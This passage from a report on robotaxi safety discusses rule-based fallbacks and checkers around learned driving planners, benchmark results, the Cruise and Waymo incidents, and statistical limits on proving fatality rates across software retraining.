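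*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) takes the replacement trajectory from the learned planner itself. (Rajkumar also co-wrote the original Simplex paper.) Its training adds penalties for leaving the road or coming close to other road users. As the car drives, the software makes small changes to the planner's top-ranked trajectory, adds the planner's second- and third-ranked trajectories, and picks whichever scores as safest. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, this cut catastrophic failures by 48 percent, from 653 to 340 out of 12,146 cases.

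"Catastrophic" here covers collisions, leaving the drivable area and heading the wrong way. Cases of leaving the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. A map shows where the road ends, so a small correction can put the car back on it. But if the planner mispredicts what the child will do, all three trajectories it offers may be based on that error, and DriveSafer has no fallback outside the planner.

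*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a second complete planner. A learned planner and a rule-based one each propose a trajectory, and a shared checker rejects any that it expects to cause a collision within two seconds. The car follows the better remaining trajectory, or makes an emergency stop if the checker rejects both. In 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, another benchmark based on recorded driving, the pair had 40 at-fault collisions without the checker and 16 with it. Ten of the 16 were artefacts that no planner could have avoided, such as scenarios that began in the middle of a crash.

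Having two planners didn't reduce collisions further, since either one alone did about as well with the same checker, but it meant the car seldom had to stop. When the checker rejected the learned planner's trajectory, the rule-based planner had an acceptable one about two-thirds of the time. The learned planner's trajectory failed in 0.37 percent of time steps and the rule-based planner's in 0.45 percent, so if their failures were unrelated, both should have failed in about 3 of the 166,806 steps. Both failed in 197. One long hazard can account for many of those steps, so the comparison is rough, but the rule-based planner was clearly more likely to fail when the learned planner did.

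| System | Test | What the researchers counted | Without the safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNet | Replayed city driving | Collisions per 1,000 miles | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Argus, around UniAD | Bench2Drive, 220 routes | Collisions per kilometre | 10.66 | 4.90 |
| CLRE, around VAD, another end-to-end model | Bench2Drive, 220 routes | Collisions per kilometre | 8.19 | 5.62 |
| DriveSafer | NAVSIM, 12,146 cases | Catastrophic failures | 653 | 340 |
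| Mosaic | nuPlan, 1,118 scenarios | At-fault collisions | 40 | 16 |

Every system improved on its own baseline, but the sizes of the improvements are not comparable. Even measurements of the same baseline on the same routes differed: for VAD without safeguards, Wang and colleagues measured 10.67 collisions per kilometre, and Hu and colleagues measured 8.19.

### Do better learned planners still need the rules?

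The baselines in these tests were weak enough that simple corrections helped a lot. Scores on the nuPlan benchmark combine collisions, progress and comfort, with a maximum of 100. Le Large and colleagues report that the learned model Diffusion Planner scores 82 alone and 93 with rule-based refinement. Their own learned planner, FlowDrive, rises from 85 to 93 with post-processing. They take these gains as evidence that rules are crucial to stability and safety.

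The best counterexample, also in their table, is GIGAFLOW, which learned to drive entirely by practising in simulated traffic with copies of itself. It scored 93.8 without any rule-based component, compared with 94.2 for Mosaic. The added rules may therefore compensate for weaknesses in planners that only imitate recorded driving, and a planner that has practised recovering from its own mistakes may need them less. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) similarly trains a planner on states connected with its errors and adds no rules on the road. It leaves heavily rule-assisted planners out of its comparison, on the grounds that external corrections make it hard to tell how good the learned planner is.

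That is a fair way to compare planners, but passengers care about how the whole car performs. A high average score also doesn't show that a planner doesn't need a checker, since one serious collision among a thousand good drives barely changes the average.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested how well hand-written planners drive using an end-to-end model's perception. Look replaced only the planner in UniAD and ran the tests in a simulator that generates realistic camera images. Nine of the sixteen hand-written planners beat the learned one, and the best scored 41.8 out of 100 against 32.0. In 31 of the 182 runs where UniAD's planner hit a car, the best hand-written planner completed the route using the same perception.

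So in about a sixth of those crashes, the information needed to avoid the collision was already in the model's readable output, and a hand-written fallback could have used it. The gains were largest with stationary and oncoming cars, and there was no gain when another car steered straight at the robotaxi. All sixteen planners collided less often per step than UniAD's, but most also drove more slowly and didn't get as far. A newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of every hand-written planner, so these results don't show that hand-written planners drive better in general.

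### What simulation leaves out

Most of these benchmarks let the car's actions change what happens next, so they are better evidence than the distance from a recorded path, which Guan and colleagues consider limited evidence of safe driving. But the tests are very short. At ten time steps per second, Mosaic's whole nuPlan test covers about 4.6 hours of driving, while Shashua estimated that human drivers go 50,000 hours between crashes that injure someone. The researchers picked scenes harder than those in an average drive, which makes each hour more informative, but nobody knows by how much, so the results cannot be converted into a crash rate for a city.

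Test results also depend on which hazards are included. Bench2Drive has 44 kinds of scenario, and a fallback written to handle the hazards in a test, such as stop signs and parked cars, will do well on it. Serious crashes may come from combinations of hazards that nobody put in the simulator. A count of collisions also gives a scrape against a kerb the same weight as running over a pedestrian.

Simulated traffic can favour hand-written rules as well. In nuPlan's reactive tests, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed based on the vehicle in front. The rule-based planner in Mosaic extends the same formula. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula-driven traffic with learned traffic that behaves more like recorded drivers, and reports that this makes the strengths of learned planners in complex interactions easier to see.

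Simulation can replay the same near miss with and without a fallback, which no road test can do safely. Measuring the rate of rare serious crashes requires a very large number of miles driven on real roads.

### Wayve's argument against hand-written rules

Wayve argues that hand-written safety logic can make a learned system less safe in unusual situations. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the company's engineers believe rules for very unusual situations are hard to write. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, said that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in such cases, whereas human drivers stay safe because they "adapt conservatively when they do not know what comes next".

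If a lorry has shed its load across a junction, a police officer might wave traffic through a red light and over the edge of the pavement. A learned planner might follow the other cars. SafetyNet's checker would reject that trajectory for running the light and leaving the drivable surface, and the robotaxi would stay stopped in front of the officer. Engineers could write an exception for police officers, but it wouldn't cover a road worker or bystander directing traffic.

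The usual reply is that a checker needs far fewer rules than a hand-written planner, because it only needs a list of things the car must not do rather than instructions for every situation. The rule "do not drive into a solid object" covers a sofa in the road even if no engineer thought of sofas. Vitelli and colleagues similarly say that hard limits take much less engineering than a formula balancing comfort, safety and progress. Shirouzu reports that Waymo, which now uses end-to-end learning, still considers hand-written rules and maps necessary for safety.

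The reply works well for collisions and physical limits, but much less well for traffic law, where the right action is sometimes to break the rule. A developer could make collision and physical limits absolute and let the planner override traffic rules, but would then need a way to stop the planner from overriding them too often.

The interPlan benchmark provides a little direct evidence. It contains 80 unusual scenes, including crashed cars, construction zones and jaywalkers. Le Large and colleagues list FlowDrive's score as 37 out of 100, or 44 with post-processing. Mosaic, which adds a rule-based planner and a shared checker, scored 54, so rules did not hinder the learned planner there. But the benchmark has only ten scenes of each kind, and because its designers had to think of them all, it can't show what happens in situations nobody anticipated.

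Wayve instead relies on caution that its system has learned. The system produces what Shirouzu calls a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it would still be cautious in a situation unlike anything in its training data. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a van but is still assessing it, and Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, would not call either approach safer.

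### Why false alarms can outnumber true ones

A fallback can also do harm in ordinary traffic by stopping the car when nothing is wrong. How often this happens depends on how rare real hazards are and how good the checker is.

In the hazard-filled simulations, Argus caught 94 percent of the situations that needed a takeover, and 64 percent of its takeovers were necessary. For every 100 real hazards, it therefore made about 94 correct takeovers and 53 needless ones. Now suppose the same monitor runs on ordinary roads, where real hazards are 1,000 times rarer per kilometre. Ordinary roads are also less confusing, so suppose that needless takeovers become ten times rarer. Over a distance containing 100 real hazards, the monitor still makes 94 correct takeovers, but the distance is now 1,000 times longer, so the needless ones number

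$$53 \times 1{,}000 \div 10 = 5{,}300$$

That is about 56 false alarms for each true one, from a monitor that looked fairly accurate in the test.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm false alarms cause. If every correct takeover prevents a crash, the monitor prevents more harm than it causes as long as a needless takeover does, on average, less than 1/56 of the harm of such a crash. Slowing slightly on an empty street easily meets that condition, but an emergency stop in front of a lorry might not.

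Engineers can trade false alarms against missed hazards, but they cannot easily reduce both. In a small trial with UniAD on ten routes, Wang and colleagues had Argus take over after a single warning. It missed no hazards, but only 30 percent of its takeovers were necessary. When they required warnings in eight out of ten checks, 60 percent of takeovers were necessary, but Argus missed half the hazards.

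A stricter check also leaves the car with fewer acceptable trajectories. CLRE normally tests a trajectory against the most likely path of each other road user. When Hu and colleagues tested against every path with at least a 10 percent probability, the share of moments with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11.2 to 22.6 percent. In another trial, they removed the term that rewards progress. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the car completed 15 of 36 routes instead of 22. Hu and colleagues caution that a stalled car may never have reached the dangerous part of its route.

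### Cruise, October 2023: a pull-over manoeuvre that injured

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise explained the cause in a recall notice the following month. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it commanded the car to move out of traffic. After some other kinds of collision, it would have kept the car where it was.

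The fallback was designed to move the car out of the traffic lane after a minor side impact, because a car stopped there can cause another crash. It worked as designed, but it chose the manoeuvre using a wrong description of the situation. A fallback that does more than stop needs its own perception, including, in this case, a way to detect a person under the car.

Koopman and Wagner argued for a simple fallback on the assumption that little else would go wrong in the few seconds it takes to pull over. In this crash, something had gone wrong before the manoeuvre began, and a few seconds were enough to worsen the injuries. Staying put would have been the safer default. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing should still move, but one that has just hit something it cannot identify has good reason to wait until a person has looked.

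### San Francisco, December 2025: many cars stopping at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at or near junctions and stayed there, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. With so many lights out at once, requests arrived faster than employees could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

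One car stopping for half a minute at a confusing junction causes little trouble, and each of these stops may have looked sensible by itself. But the power cut triggered the same fallback in many cars at once, and they all depended on the same group of employees. This was a common-cause failure in the fallback rather than in the planner or the checker. Stopped cars can also block fire engines and ambulances, which matters more than usual during a city-wide emergency.

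Tests of single cars would not reveal this problem. Most of the checkers described above evaluate only the next few seconds, and a stationary car is nearly always acceptable for that long. Tsai and Hariri found something similar on a smaller scale in a highway simulation, where a checker that also evaluated the rest of the trip raised the share of successful trips from 44 to 73 percent. A robotaxi company would have to extend the check further, to what happens to the street if every car in the fleet makes the same decision.

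Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should leave fewer cars stranded, but the cars will also act more often without a person confirming the decision.

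## Can road statistics carry the safety case, and do they survive retraining?

A developer that bases its safety case on crash rates instead of a fallback needs many driverless miles. Waymo publishes its mileage, and its fleet has driven enough miles to support clear conclusions about injuries, but not yet about deaths.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever caused them, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

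| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92 to 98% |

Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as bars on a chart. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published rates, with the human rate taken as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

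The interval for serious-injury crashes is wide because Waymo had only about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo confirms these cases from police reports, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

The human rates come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because a federal estimate suggests that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, that rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

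In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure is the difference between the number of injury crashes Waymo had and an estimate of how many human drivers would have had. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 510. The benefit is large either way, but the method is too uncertain to support "at least".

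The comparison also favours Waymo in other ways. Its cars sometimes travel empty, and they never contain a driver who could be hurt. This probably explains little of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. Waymo also counts a crash only if something touched its car, to match the way police records count vehicles. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide without touching it, the comparison omits the crash, so it can understate the risk of a fallback that sometimes stops needlessly.

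### Who has checked the figures

Waymo employees wrote the papers behind the method, and the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published them. The company takes its crash data from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it offers the data for download so that others can repeat the calculation. It has also studied insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. Having newer vehicles therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

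*Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the IIHS researchers read 736 crash reports and judged that only 22 percent described something a reasonable person would have reported, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

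The injury result is very close to Waymo's own figure. The result for all police-reportable crashes varied by city, with 76 percent fewer in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. So if Waymo's checker causes needless braking, it has not done so often enough to raise rear-end collisions above the rate for human drivers.

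IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Other companies can keep their driverless mileage private, which prevents outsiders from calculating their crash rates. IIHS also says that reading every crash report by hand will not be practical as fleets grow.

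Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. It found that a striking number involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo filed the reports, so they give the company's account of each crash. If they are accurate, even a better planner could not prevent all the remaining crashes.

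### Too few deaths to judge

Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by 28 August 2026 and reported no finding that Waymo was at fault in any of them.

The known cases show that the word "involved" can reveal little about a car's role in a crash. NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 collision in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after a crash with a Waymo car that was turning right. In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man who had walked into the road, and he fell into the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports. Police said a Waymo car then hit him, while Waymo said its car had already slowed to about 5 miles per hour and that he struck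 its left rear.

In some deadly situations, a robotaxi has nothing to decide. In November 2026, a truck going more than 80 miles per hour on a 35-mile-per-hour road in Phoenix hit a Waymo car waiting at a traffic light, according to the company's statement in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. One person suffered life-threatening injuries.

For a human baseline, *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's estimate for the first half of 2026 is lower, at 1.02 (reported by Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). But the rate for the first half of 2025 was also below that year's average, so the full-year figure is the better baseline.

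The $3/n$ rule for trials without a failure also works for miles without a death. If a fleet's true rate is $\lambda$ deaths per mile, its probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A fleet therefore needs about 270 million death-free miles to show that its death rate is no higher than 1.10 per 100 million miles, or about 290 million to show that it is no higher than the half-year rate of 1.02. Each death increases the number of miles needed.

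| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 270 million |
| 1 | 430 million |
| 2 | 570 million |
| 3 | 700 million |

Waymo's fleet had probably driven a little over 300 million miles by late August 2026. Three fatal collisions over that distance give a rate of about 1 per 100 million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 2.9. Three crashes are too few to tell whether Waymo's cars have a fifth of the human rate or more than twice that rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

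The national rate is also a poor match. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved, so a two-car crash with one death counts once, not twice. If a developer counted only the deaths its own cars caused, the human rate would also have to leave out drivers who were not at fault, and it would then be lower than 1.10. Waymo might have caused no deaths in 300 million miles, which seems just enough for a comparison with 1.10 but not with the lower rate.

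Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far autonomous cars would have to drive to match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' fatality rate is no higher, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the cars' fatality rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

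An older result is bleaker. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered systems that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, such as the flight controls of an airliner. Suppose an assessor begins with no reason to think one failure rate likelier than another, and then observes $n$ hours without a failure. The probability that the next $m$ hours will also be free of failure is

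$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

If $m$ equals $n$, the probability is one half, so a system that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another year. An even chance of working for a billion hours would require a billion hours of prior operation without failure, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone could not support such claims, and Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA.

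Human drivers set a much easier standard than airliners do. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it can cover 270 million miles in about 16 months. Collecting that much evidence seemed impractical in 2016, but a single company's fleet can now do it, provided that all of its miles count as evidence about the same driver.

### What a retrained release inherits

Waymo says it continually collects examples of poor driving, retrains its models and puts improved versions on the road. The 271.3 million miles were therefore driven by many releases. If only a release's own miles count toward its record, each new release starts with zero miles.

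Eight weeks without a death is weak evidence about a new release's fatality rate. If the release covers 32 million miles in that time, the upper bound on its rate is 3 divided by 32 million, or about 9 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than eight times the human rate. A driver as dangerous as the average human would have about a 70 percent chance of covering that distance without a death, and a driver three times as dangerous would have about a 35 percent chance. Waiting 16 months for better evidence would mean keeping the old release on the road, with all its known faults.

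Koopman's objection that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle" applies here. In his interview with Yoshida, he did not present this as a reason for Waymo to avoid the switch, which he had heard about only as speculation. He also said that a new model tends to look better at first because nobody has enough experience with it to know its problems.

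His objection is strongest when the architecture changes. A modular stack might hit the child on the scooter because it briefly dropped her from its object list, while an end-to-end model might detect her and still drive on because children at the kerb usually waited in its training data. Miles driven by the modular stack provide no evidence about the second kind of failure. A change of hardware raises similar doubts, and Waymo is now preparing its sixth-generation system for a new Hyundai vehicle.

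Ordinary retraining keeps the architecture and most of the data, so more of the old evidence should still apply. But training can change every weight in a network, and a release that drives better on average may have become worse at something rare. In an interview with Yoshida, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, pointed to videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic and suspected that end-to-end learning was the cause. This was a guess, because Waymo had not said what software those cars ran.

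Outsiders cannot settle such questions from the published data. Waymo's downloadable data breaks down its miles by location but not by software release. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the federal report on the Tempe crash, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, identifies the software only as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10", which could cover many releases.

Waymo defends combining miles from different software releases. Its data page says that researchers commonly do the same for older safety technology, and that studies of automatic emergency braking combine products from several manufacturers. Splitting the miles would also leave too few in each group for a statistical result. This is a good reason to combine releases when measuring whether robotaxis have reduced injuries so far, but it doesn't help determine whether next month's release is safe. Waymo agrees that these are separate questions. It uses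 the crash data to check its safety process after the fact, and decides on each new release through a safety case and approval criteria.

One encouraging sign in the combined data is that Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and again at 271 million. For the total to stay this steady, the reduction over the newest 50 million miles must have been roughly 80 to 85 percent, unless Waymo changed its method in between. Injury crashes therefore did not become much more common, whatever software changes Waymo made that spring. This would be some evidence against Koopman's worry if Waymo introduced its new architecture during that period, but the company has not said when the change reached its taxis.

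### Less severe crashes as an early warning

A developer can judge a release by less severe crashes, which happen far more often than deaths. Over 32 million miles, human drivers would have about 120 injury crashes and Waymo's recent releases about 21. If a new release also had 21, eight weeks of driving would be enough to show that it is clearly better than human drivers. That can also be long enough to compare serious-injury crashes. If a release has none in 32 million miles, the upper bound on its rate is 0.09 per million miles, less than half the human rate of 0.21.

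The same counts can reveal a release that has become much worse. If injury crashes doubled, Waymo would see about 43 in eight weeks instead of 21 and could hardly miss the change. A rise of a fifth would bring the count to about 26, which could easily happen by chance.

Using these counts to draw conclusions about deaths also assumes that the proportion of crashes that kill stays roughly the same. Waymo's record gives reason to doubt this. About one in 18 injury crashes among human drivers involves a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 60 among Waymo's cars, although the Waymo figure depends on only three crashes. If a change of driver can alter the proportion this much, retraining might alter it too.

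Suppose a release has 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, of which 0.5 on average are fatal. After retraining, it behaves as before except that in one situation it fails to brake for pedestrians at speed. Fatal crashes quadruple from 0.5 to 2 per 100 million miles, but injury crashes, the early indicator, rise only from 67 to 68.5, or about half an extra crash in eight weeks.

Breaking the crashes down by type would help. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians by June 2026, compared with 93 for the human benchmark, so two or three more in eight weeks would stand out. Minor bumps are much less useful because they may have little in common with the crashes that kill people. In 41 percent of the vehicle collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mile per hour.

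### Simulating each release

Simulation can test a release before anyone rides in it. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replayed them with its own software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can repeat a test like this for every release and compare the results case by case, without waiting for rare events on the road.

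But those crashes came from human mistakes such as speeding, and a learned planner might fail in ways that human drivers do not. Waymo addresses this partly by simulating a large amount of driving. It says its evaluation system examines tens of billions of simulated miles. Human drivers would have hundreds of fatal crashes over that distance. Whether the simulation includes the failures a learned planner would have on real roads depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones.

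Simulating more miles does not help with mistakes that the planner, the Simulator and the Critic all inherit from their shared foundation model. Suppose that model has learned from its recordings that children on scooters almost always slow down at the kerb. Simulated children will then almost always slow down too, so the planner will rarely be trained on one who doesn't. If the planner passes close to the kerb without slowing, the Critic may not flag it, because it also predicts that the child will slow down. The release could pass its tests over billions of simulated miles and still hit a real child who rides straight into the road.

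The same foundation model also affects how driving faults are fixed. In the cycle Waymo describes, the Critic flags an example of poor driving, and engineers use it to produce better alternatives for training. The Simulator then tests the retrained planner, and the Critic verifies the fix. An error in the shared model could affect the search for faults, the test and the verification.

Sharing a model also has advantages. A large model trained on all of Waymo's data probably imitates traffic better than three small ones trained separately, which matters because an unrealistic simulator would also miss dangers. The three systems need not make identical mistakes despite their common origin, since Waymo adapts each to a different task. The Critic can also use recordings of what the child did, whereas the planner had to predict it.

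Waymo also has evidence from outside the model, and mentions human experts and feedback from riders and the public. Crash reports are better still, because collisions happen whether or not a model predicted them. The road data would be most informative if compared with the Simulator's predictions. If Waymo had published a predicted injury rate for each of its last 20 releases, and the actual rates had been close, outsiders would have good reason to believe the prediction for the next release. Predictions of deaths would still be harder to check.

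Past releases can also serve as a test of the approval process. If 30 releases have passed and none turned out to be dangerous, the same $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on the share of approved releases that are dangerous. This assumes that the next release comes from the same process, which is plausible for routine retraining but not for the first release with a new architecture. A dangerous release could also be counted as safe, because a fault that causes one extra death in 50 million miles could go unnoticed during the few weeks the release is on the road.

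### Partial credit for earlier releases

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to give a new release partial credit for the 271 million miles already driven. Giving it no credit would discard useful evidence, and giving it full credit would assume that nothing important has changed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to self-driving cars.

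An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a complete set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, which few assessors could honestly supply. The conservative method needs much less, such as a single statement of 90 percent confidence that the release meets a certain target. It then uses the most pessimistic answer given by any set of beliefs that fits that statement.

Let $\theta$ be the assessor's initial confidence that the fatality rate is no higher than a target $t$, and let $h$ be the human rate. In the most pessimistic case, the rate is exactly $t$ if the release meets its target and just above $h$ if it does not. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the release is at least as safe as human drivers is then at least

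$$\frac{\theta e^{-tn}}{\theta e^{-tn} + (1-\theta)e^{-hn}}$$

If the human death rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, the target is one tenth of that, and initial confidence is 90 percent, then confidence rises to 92.5 percent after 32 million death-free miles and to 95 percent after about 75 million. A developer with no prior evidence needs 270 million death-free miles to reach 95 percent.

Most of that confidence comes from the 90 percent assumed at the start. With an initial confidence of 50 percent, the release would need about 300 million miles to reach 95 percent, and the method would save no miles. The assessor therefore has to justify the 90 percent with other evidence, such as simulation, engineering analysis or the record of earlier releases. If the simulation tools make the same mistakes as the planner, the 90 percent may be too high, and 32 million miles of driving will do little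 to correct it.

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) assess a new system by combining the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that the old release was at least as safe as human drivers, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse than the old. In the worst case, the two doubts don't overlap, so they add up to 15 percent, and the assessor can be only 85 percent sure that the new release is at least as safe as human drivers.

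If a developer retrains ten times and each change adds 2 percentage points of doubt, the worst-case doubt grows by 20 percentage points unless new miles reduce it. Frequent retraining can therefore reduce confidence faster than driving restores it, even if every release is better than the last. The calculation also quantifies Koopman's objection. An assessor might reasonably put the chance that a new release is no worse at 98 percent after routine retraining, but it is hard to say what evidence would justify even 90 percent after a change from a modular stack to an end-to-end model.

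These methods also assume that future driving will resemble past driving. Adding freeways, snow or a new city changes a fleet's risk even if its software stays the same. All of Waymo's published comparisons are for surface streets, and none of its five cities has much snow.

### A good average and an unreasonable risk

Mobileye argues that even a perfectly measured average would not be enough. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the car's mean time between failures (MTBF) to be at least as long as a human driver's. It also requires the car to be free of unreasonable risk, and the developer to say openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

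The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat it merely by avoiding the crashes that drink and distraction cause, while still driving worse than a careful person in some situations. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers too, but says nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. For its simulated tests, it uses a model of a sober, attentive driver.

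Another reason is that people expect drivers to avoid reckless behaviour whether or not it causes a crash. If a robotaxi fleet prevented 50 serious injuries a year but regularly passed the child's scooter with a few centimetres to spare, few parents would think the lower injury count excused it. The near misses would not appear in the crash data unless one became a collision.

In November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction zone on US 101 and another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that the construction-zone cases involved no injuries or collisions, but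 it suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

Waymo's published comparison would not count these incidents, because it covers only crashes on surface streets. They also bear on retraining. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because its software failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, and that the November cases came after it had taken corrective action. The hazard remained after Waymo had worked on it and believed it had reduced it, while its cars were having 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

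Requiring developers to remove every such hazard before they deploy also delays any safety benefit from their cars. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the choice between deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early deployment could prevent more harm. If Waymo's injury figures are roughly right, people are injured in each month of delay whom its cars would have kept safe. But Mobileye's second requirement allows some risk. A developer could keep its cars on city streets, where their record is good, and withdraw them from freeways until they can recognise a construction zone.

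## What do published safety cases and regulators ask for?

The main industry standards define safety as freedom from unreasonable risk, which is also Mobileye's second requirement, and US law defines motor vehicle safety in similar terms. The definition doesn't specify what a developer has to show. Under ISO 26262, one of those standards, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances, which doesn't set a numerical limit. A developer can test how the car behaves, count crashes on the road, or argue from the car's design, as the fallback argument does. Published safety cases and regulations combine these kinds of evidence in different proportions.

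### Waymo's release criteria

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo constructs its safety case but gives no results. The paper divides hazards into architectural (such as a failed sensor), behavioural (such as driving too close to a cyclist) and operational (such as a mistake by the staff who assist the cars remotely). For each kind, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, which define an acceptable level of risk, and validation targets, the values it must reach to argue that it has met those criteria.

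Two years later, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) set out twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release. The table sorts ten of them by the kind of evidence they need.

| Criterion | Kind of evidence | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Design | What could cause each hazard, how likely and how harmful it is, and whether engineers have dealt with it |
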